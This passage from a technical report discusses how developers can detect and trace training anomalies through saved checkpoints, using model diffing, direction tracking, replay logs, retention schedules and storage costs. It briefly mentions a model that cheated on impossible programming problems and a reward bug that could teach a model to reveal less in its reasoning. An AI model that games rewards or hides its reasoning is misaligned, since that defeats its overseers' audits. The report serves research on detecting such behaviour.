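The trace may still have been readable, because the agent's success also depends on how well it uses a tool. For one model that cheated on impossible programming problems, a sparse autoencoder highlighted features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. All the models had gone through the second stage before the audit, so there is no result from before that stage. None of the tools compared two models. The second stage also included fresh examples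 of the hidden behaviour, which would have helped preserve it.

The missing comparison should be easy to make for anyone who has the two sets of weight changes separately. A diffing tool could compare the original Llama with the model that has only the first set, then with the model that has both. Any drop in readability would come from the second stage of training. Replacing that stage with ordinary chat training that contains no new examples of the behaviour would make the test more relevant to an accident.

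### How features change during pretraining

A trace may also become hard to find because the model reorganises its features as it learns. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracked such changes by training crosscoders on two or three checkpoints from the same pretraining run. It covered three open models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about one billion parameters.

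To find out which features the model actually used, they gave it sentences in which the next word had to agree with the subject, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". For each sentence $x$ they calculated

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong word})-\log p(\text{correct word})$$

and estimated how much $m$ would rise if they switched off a given feature. A rise means that the feature was helping. If $E_c$ is this effect at checkpoint $c$, the checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect is

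$$\text{share}_c=\frac{|E_c|}{|E_1|+|E_2|+|E_3|}$$

Some of the features in Pythia, at checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, had the following shares:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| "man", alone or inside a word | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0% | 100% | 0% |
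| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early features tend to respond to particular words and endings, while later ones respond to grammatical categories. Bayazit and colleagues describe a gradual shift from features for single tokens or single languages to more general ones. The feature for "man" had almost no effect on the task at the middle checkpoint, but by the end it was about as important as at the beginning. Someone who stopped tracking it at the middle checkpoint would have concluded that it no longer mattered.

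The model's skill can meanwhile stay about the same. OLMo's accuracy on these sentences mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. BLOOM followed a similar pattern. This is good evidence that a behaviour can stay stable while the internals that produce it change, as they would have to for the behaviour to outlast its original trace.

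A reward bug could become entangled in the same way. A bad batch might create a feature for leaving out details in reports on misuse, and later training might absorb it into a general feature for brief answers. The final-model diff would show a model more inclined to be brief, which nobody would find alarming. The bracket diff would have shown the narrower feature before it merged.

However, Bayazit and colleagues studied grammar, which is useful in nearly every sentence, so training constantly pushes the model to preserve and improve it. A rare bad habit has no such support and may fade. The gaps between their checkpoints were also far larger than a typical run of reinforcement learning. The shares are relative, so a feature with a small share at one checkpoint may still be active there but contribute little to this task.

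### Following a direction through later checkpoints

With a bracket, the developer knows what to look for and doesn't have to pick it out of thousands of differences in the final-model diff. If the bracket diff produced a direction in the activations, the developer can measure that direction in every later checkpoint. Nobody appears to have done this for a training anomaly, but the tools exist.

The cleanest version uses two replays, one with the bad batch and one with a substitute. Let $\Delta_0$ be the average difference between their activations on a fixed set of texts once the batch has had its full effect, and $\Delta_n$ the same average $n$ updates later. The share of the original trace that remains along the original direction is

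$$\frac{\Delta_n\cdot\Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert^2}=\frac{\lVert\Delta_n\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\times\cos(\Delta_n,\Delta_0)$$

Developers should report the two factors on the right separately. If the difference has shrunk to 70% of its original length and the cosine has fallen to 0.5, only 35% remains along the original direction. A developer who looked only at that direction would think about two-thirds of the trace had gone, when most of the difference remained but pointed in another direction. Since replays also drift apart by chance, the developer should calculate the same numbers for pairs of replays that differ only in an ordinary batch. The texts should be on the subject of the bad episodes, because the mixing experiment suggests that the effect on unrelated text may disappear first.

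With only the original run, the developer can compare each later checkpoint with the one from before the anomaly and measure how far the activations have moved along the suspected direction. Ordinary training moves them along every direction to some extent, so the developer also needs to measure movement along directions from control brackets for comparison. Repeating the measurement at many checkpoints helps because a direction that turns gradually is easier to follow in small steps, and a feature such as the one for "man" in Pythia might reappear after seeming to vanish.

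The developer should also check that the direction still affects the model's behaviour. Kassem and colleagues tested the directions they found by adding them to and subtracting them from the activations of both the original and the fine-tuned model, and watching how the answers changed. Earlier work had found that the direction behind some misbehaviour exists before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only makes the model use it more reliably. The same could be true of a bad batch, so adding the direction might produce the behaviour even in the checkpoint from before the anomaly. A better test is to find the smallest addition that produces the behaviour in each checkpoint. If a late checkpoint needs a noticeably smaller addition than the one from before the anomaly, and the control directions show no such change, some of the effect has probably survived.

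### Removing the direction from the finished model

To find out whether the behaviour still depends on the direction, the developer can remove it from the finished model and repeat the behavioural tests. The developer can use the same replacement that Minder and colleagues used to test their average difference. For a direction $d$ of length 1, with the finished model and the checkpoint from before the anomaly running on the same text, the calculation is

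$$\tilde h_{\text{final}}=h_{\text{final}}-d\,d^{\top}\left(h_{\text{final}}-h_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Everything at right angles to $d$ stays the same. The developer would then test the suspected behaviour itself instead of the model's text predictions.

This test needs a careful control. Removing a random direction usually has almost no effect, because the model may not use it, so nearly any direction the model does use would look important by comparison. Minder and colleagues instead made 64 control directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random places in ordinary conversations. For an anomaly, it would also be useful to test directions from control brackets.

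Even with good controls, the method can fail if the two models differ too much. The fine-tuned Gemma model had changed so much that replacing its activations along almost any direction made its predictions worse. A finished model may differ even more from a checkpoint saved halfway through training. In that case, the developer could replace the part of the finished model's activations along $d$ with that model's own average on ordinary text, which avoids mixing activations from two models.

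If removing the direction sharply reduces the behaviour and removing the controls does not, the finished model still relies on what the bracket diff showed, even if it didn't show up in the final-model diff. If the behaviour survives the removal, the result is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may have moved to other directions since the anomaly. Minder and colleagues removed the first five average differences throughout fine-tuning, so that the model couldn't use those directions while it learned the false facts. A substantial trace still appeared in all three models, perhaps because training used other directions for the same purpose.

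The finished model's habit of revealing less in its reasoning may also have nothing to do with the bad batch, even though the batch once pushed the model the same way. Many other parts of training could teach it this. To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs to replay training without the batch for long enough to see whether the habit develops anyway. Longer replays accumulate more random variation, so the question is easier to settle for a late anomaly than for an early one.

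## Deciding which checkpoints to keep

A developer can compare the checkpoints from just before and just after a bad batch only if both still exist when somebody discovers the problem. Developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely, as Choi and colleagues note, so they mainly have to decide which ones to delete. The K2 Team later kept only about one in 20. Keeping so few makes sense if checkpoints are used only to restart a crashed run, but an investigator needs older ones, and the developer has to choose them before knowing where the anomaly will be.

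Chen and colleagues trained six models with reinforcement learning and saved a feature graph for each. They later decided to rebuild every graph on one type of graphics processor, but they had already deleted one model's weights and could not rebuild its graph from the saved copy. Retraining with the same seed would probably have produced a different model, so they were left with five models and ten pairs to compare instead of 15.

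### How long to keep them

The delay between an anomaly and its discovery matters most in deciding which checkpoints to keep. Anthropic disclosed the larger of its two reasoning errors two months after publishing the system card for Opus 4.6, one of the affected models. A developer who deletes intermediate checkpoints at release could easily lose the relevant ones before anyone asks for them.

Many developers would naturally choose a rolling window, which keeps every checkpoint for a fixed time. Suppose that discovery takes 60 days on average and that the delays follow an exponential distribution. A window of $W$ days then still contains the checkpoints with probability

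$$1-e^{-W/60}$$

This is 39% for a 30-day window, 63% for 60 days and 95% for 180 days. The developer can replace the invented average with one from its own records by averaging the number of days between each past bug's first affected batch and its discovery. But that average will be too low, because the records don't yet include the bugs that take longest to find.

Deleting checkpoints once they have been reviewed may work better than deleting them at a set age. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a system for governments to check that companies follow rules on large training runs. Each company would keep a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints) until an inspector had examined it. A developer could do the same with each stretch of checkpoints, keeping it until somebody had read a sample of episodes from that part of training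 and the exact inputs to their rewards. Such a sample would usually miss a rare error, so the developer should still keep some checkpoints after the review and stop all deletion as soon as anyone suspects a problem.

### The storage bill for a 70-billion-parameter model

A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight. A training state also includes Adam's two averages and usually a more precise copy of the weights, at 4 bytes per parameter each. With all three, the total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB. A hundred checkpoints take 14 TB, and a hundred training states take 98 TB.

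The diffing tools need only the weights, while an exact replay needs the training state. For a run of 210,000 updates, the length of the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model, the difference is considerable:

| What the developer keeps | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Weights every 5,000 updates | 42 | 6 TB |
| Training state every 5,000 updates | 42 | 41 TB |
| Weights every 250 updates | 840 | 118 TB |
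| Training state every 250 updates | 840 | 823 TB |

To compare this with the cost of training, assume storage costs \$20 per terabyte per month and a graphics processor costs \$2 per hour. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. With 4 million tokens per batch and 400 trillion calculations per second on each processor, one update takes about 70 processor-minutes and costs \$2.33. The whole run costs about \$490,000.

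Storing the weights every 250 updates then costs about \$2,400 a month, or 0.5% of the training cost. Storing the full training state at the same interval costs about \$16,500 a month, or 3.4%. Shavit expects companies to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Keeping all 840 sets of weights for a year would add about 6%, which is between those two figures.

Reinforcement learning runs are often much shorter, so the developer can save checkpoints closer together. A run of 1,000 updates with a checkpoint every ten would need 14 TB for the weights, which would cost \$280 a month to store. One bad batch would account for 10% to 32% of the change between neighbouring checkpoints, far more than if they were 250 updates apart. With a run this short, the developer has little reason to delete any checkpoints until long after release.

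Some post-training changes only a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning runs, the added weights were 0.37% of the model. At that proportion, a training state for the 70-billion-parameter model would take only 3.6 GB, plus a single copy of the unchanged weights.

### Four ways to choose

A rolling window is one of four basic schemes. The developer can also keep permanent anchors at the boundaries between training stages, save checkpoints whenever a monitor raises an alarm, or combine regular anchors with logs complete enough to replay the training between them. For the example run, they compare as follows:

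| Scheme | Storage | Questions it can answer | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights every 250 updates for the last 25,000 updates | 14 TB | What a recent batch changed, compared with its neighbours | Discovery comes too late |
| Ten permanent training states at stage boundaries | 10 TB | Which stage introduced a behaviour | The change is small, or the developer needs to know which batch caused it |
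| One training state before each alarm and the weights after it | 1.1 TB per alarm | What the flagged batch changed, including by replay | The anomaly raises no alarm |
| A training state every 5,000 updates, the training data and a log of its order | 45 TB | What any batch changed | The replay doesn't reproduce the original run closely enough |

Where the developer places the permanent anchors matters more than how many there are. Good places are the start of each stage and just before any change to the reward code, the graders or the mix of tasks, since many bugs enter the run through one of these changes. If the error is as widespread as the 8% one, the developer could go back to the training state saved before the change and replay the next stretch with correct rewards.

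A jump in the loss, an unusually large gradient or a sudden change in the average reward can trigger an alarm. The alarms can be sensitive, because a false one costs only about \$22 a month in storage. But they are most likely to miss the errors that are hardest to find later. For example, the loss and the average reward may look normal even when the grader can read the chain of thought. An alarm can save an earlier checkpoint only if it still exists, so this scheme also needs at least a short rolling window of recent checkpoints.

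Keeping anchors with logs lets a developer answer the most questions, including ones about batches that nobody suspected at the time, because the developer can rerun a stretch of training and save new checkpoints as close together as necessary. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for outside inspectors, who could ask a company to retrain one segment, save more checkpoints within it, and repeat this until checking the remaining gaps takes little compute.

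### What a replay needs

*Unlearning at Scale* (X, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts of such logs. It uses them to remove selected examples from a model by returning to an earlier training state and repeating the training without them. The same method works for removing a bad batch.

The log has a 32-byte entry for each microbatch, a group of examples small enough for the processor to handle at once. Each entry contains the random seed, the learning rate, the update number, the number of examples, a marker for the end of a batch, and codes for detecting errors. A separate list identifies the examples in order. With these records, X repeated the training of three models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and reproduced every weight and the optimizer state exactly. Replays with some examples removed also matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit. However, the two runs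 shared most of their code, so a mistake there could have affected both without causing a mismatch.

X removed the same examples from the smallest model's training data in three ways: leaving their places empty, shrinking the affected groups, or packing the remaining examples into new groups. All three runs trained on the same remaining data but ended with different weights. A developer who saved only the order of the examples, and not how they were grouped, could therefore mistake a change in grouping for an effect of the bad batch.

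In reinforcement learning, the log must also include what the model wrote and how the graders scored it. A full set of records would contain:

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights and Adam's averages | With different averages, the same weights receive different updates |
| Order and grouping of the examples | Regrouping alone changes the final weights |
| Random seeds and learning rates | Both affect the updates directly |
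| Software versions, processor type and number of processors | All can change how the computer rounds numbers |
| Episodes and the probability of each token when the model wrote it | Many reinforcement-learning methods use these probabilities in the update |
| Rewards, the exact inputs to the graders, and the graders themselves | The developer needs them to find wrong scores and calculate correct ones |

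These logs are small compared with checkpoints. In X's experiments, they took about 50 to 200 bytes per example. At 200 bytes, 210,000 batches of 1,000 examples would need 42 GB, less than a third of one copy of the weights. X reports that the log for the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.037% of a checkpoint's size. That checkpoint had only 4 bytes per parameter, probably because it came from before the first update, when Adam had no averages to save. The log would be an even smaller fraction of a later training state.

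Episodes take more space, but not much more. A million episodes of 10,000 tokens, with 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability, would take 80 GB. If a frontier run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research's reviewer guessed for one OpenAI model, its episodes would take 80 TB. Screenshots from computer-use tasks could add a lot to this.

The developer has to start these records before training, because nobody can reconstruct missing seeds or groupings afterwards. X achieved exact replay only on single processors with fixed software, and reported no results for training across many processors. A developer of a large model should therefore replay a short stretch early in the run and check how closely it matches the saved weights. In the 70-billion-parameter example, replaying 250 updates would cost about \$580, a reasonable price for finding an incomplete log early enough to fix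 it.

Saved checkpoints may not include everything a replay needs, as the two public models from earlier sections show. Researchers could resume OLMo's original training because its developers had published the optimizer's averages. Pythia's developers had not published them, so researchers had to simulate its updates.

### Storing training states or recomputing them

The best spacing between saved training states depends on how often the developer expects to investigate. Su and colleagues report that keeping evidence every 2,000 updates instead of every update reduced storage by a factor of 1,996 for a small Qwen3 model, but an inspector then has to replay longer stretches of training.

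Suppose a run has $N$ updates and the developer saves a training state every $s$ updates. Storing one state costs $a$ in total, replaying one update costs $b$, and the developer expects $q$ investigations. The suspected batch will be on average $s/2$ updates after the nearest earlier state, so the expected cost is

$$C(s)=\frac{aN}{s}+\frac{q\,b\,s}{2}$$

The cost is lowest when

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{2aN}{qb}}$$

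At the prices above, storing one state for a year costs \$235. The best spacing is about 6,500 updates for one investigation and about 3,300 for four. The K2 Team's spacing of 5,000 is in the same range, although its model and costs were different.

This calculation assumes that a replay is as good as the original, which is doubtful for a large run because of rounding noise. The developer can compensate by saving the weights more often than the full training state. The saved weights record what happened in the actual run, and an investigator can use them to check at several points whether a replay is still close to it.

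Replaying up to a suspected batch and a little beyond is enough to measure its immediate effect. It is much more expensive to produce a corrected version of the finished model, because the developer has to repeat everything after the earliest bad example. X calculates that if $m$ bad examples are scattered at random over a run, the expected share of training to repeat is about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

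Removing one randomly placed example means repeating 50% of the training on average, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. When X removed 1,013 random examples from the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, hardly less than the 3,183 seconds of the original training. By contrast, for a group of examples late in the smallest model's training, X had to repeat only 41% of the updates. The smaller of Anthropic's errors would probably fall between these two cases.

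### Thinning old checkpoints

The developer can gradually widen the gaps between checkpoints as they age, instead of deleting every checkpoint at a certain age. In the schedule below, the spacing doubles each time the age of the checkpoints doubles, so the developer only has to delete every other checkpoint when a group reaches the next age. The last column repeats the earlier estimates of how much of the difference between neighbouring checkpoints is due to one bad batch.

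| Age in updates | Keep the weights every | Number kept | Bad batch's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 250 | 20 | 0.4–6% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.2–4% |
| 10,000–20,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1–3% |
| 20,000–40,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.05–2% |
| 40,000–80,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 0.03–2% |
| 80,000–160,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 0.01–1% |
| 160,000–210,000 | 16,000 | 3 | 0.006–0.8% |

The developer keeps 73 sets of weights instead of 840, using about 10 TB. Also saving a training state every 5,000 updates brings the total to about 51 TB, which costs about \$1,000 a month, or 0.2% of the training cost.

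Thinning suits this problem fairly well because it leaves checkpoints closest together near the end of the run, where later training has the least time to remove an anomaly's effects. Checkpoint age should therefore be measured in updates rather than days, so that thinning stops when training does. The start of post-training needs an exception because small changes early in fine-tuning can also have large effects.

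The main drawback of thinning is the loss of many control brackets. If the suspected bracket is 4,000 updates wide and lies in the oldest part of its group, the developer can combine newer checkpoints into brackets of the same width, but gets only 20 brackets in total. The smallest possible $p$ in the ranking test is then 0.05, and it is higher if some brackets aren't comparable because the learning rate or the data changed too much.

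### Repairing a model from an old checkpoint

Machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data, can also use a model's training history. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes saving the weight change from each batch that contains sensitive data, then subtracting those changes from the finished model if someone asks for the data to be removed. In tests on small image classifiers, this removed information about the data with little loss of accuracy, as long as the data appeared in only a few batches.

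Saving every update to a large language model would be too expensive. One update to the 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB, so 210,000 of them would take 29,400 TB. At \$20 per terabyte, storing them for a month would cost more than the whole training run. Graves and colleagues suggest that storage usually costs less than retraining, but that is true here only if the developer saves the updates from just a few batches.

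Subtracting an old update can also make the model worse. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the result differs from a model that never saw the batch, because every later update depended on the subtracted one. In a direction with $\eta h=0.001$, the mathematics of fading suggests that 37% of the original change remains after 1,000 updates. Subtracting the whole change would then leave an error in the opposite direction equal to 63% of the original change, which is more than the 37% the developer wanted to remove. With Adam, the saved update is also a poor record of the batch, because 90% of the momentum comes from earlier batches.

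Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, need only one earlier checkpoint. They take a checkpoint $\theta_0$ from before the unwanted data, train it on that data to get $\theta_1$, and subtract a multiple of the difference from the finished model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{final}}-\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The researchers tested this on three benchmarks. In one, training on false documents had damaged the model's knowledge of famous people and things, and the aim was to restore it. Their method often did better than methods that use only the finished model. They suspect that the data's effect is harder to estimate accurately from a model that has already learned the data. Checkpoints closer to the unwanted data worked better, but some from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier were still useful.

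This is a good argument for keeping at least a few permanent anchors. If the checkpoints around an anomaly are gone, the developer can train an anchor on the bad episodes and use the resulting change as a rough guide to what to look for in the finished model. The estimate may be quite wrong, because the anchor might learn something different from those episodes than the original model did. There is also no evidence yet that the method can undo a reward bug, because Rezaei and colleagues worked with sets of documents.

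### Security and privacy

Every stored checkpoint is another copy of the model that someone could steal. A checkpoint from late in training may be almost as capable as the finished model, and one from before safety training may be more willing to help with harmful requests. Shavit points out that people can copy leaked weights without detection and run them on consumer hardware. This is a serious objection to keeping hundreds of checkpoints on the network researchers use every day.

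Investigations rarely need an answer within minutes, so the developer can encrypt old checkpoints and keep them offline. Shavit's proposal for inspections would also suit internal investigations. The developer first records a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later, it opens the file only on an isolated group of computers, where investigators run their tests and take away only the results. As X notes, hashes don't protect against someone who can change both the file and the recorded hash, so a different team should keep the hashes.

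Keeping old checkpoints may also conflict with privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and Graves and colleagues cite guidance that allows up to a month to do so. X deliberately leaves open whether this right covers model weights. But an old intermediate checkpoint may reveal more than the finished model, because a language model's memory of a text tends to be strongest at the first checkpoint after training on it. Graves and colleagues assume in their tests that an attacker has no access to earlier versions, so repairing only the finished model would not be enough if the old ones leaked.

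The data logs are easier to handle. X removes the text of an example but keeps its place in the order, and the replay treats that place as empty. A developer can still compare replays with and without a bad batch, because both have the same gap, but can no longer reproduce that stretch of the original run exactly. Even the list of examples can be sensitive if it contains names or account numbers, so X recommends replacing these with codes that only someone with a secret key can link to a person.

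Deletion duties can be a reason to keep some checkpoints. X needs a checkpoint from before the model saw the data, as do Rezaei and colleagues, and a developer who has deleted all of these may have to retrain from scratch to remove the data's influence properly. But the developer may have to delete later checkpoints. Deletion conflicts most with studying the anomaly when the anomaly is itself a leak of personal data into training, because an erasure request may then cover both the bad examples and the checkpoint that shows their effect most clearly. In that case the developer should run the comparison immediately and keep only results that don't reveal the data.
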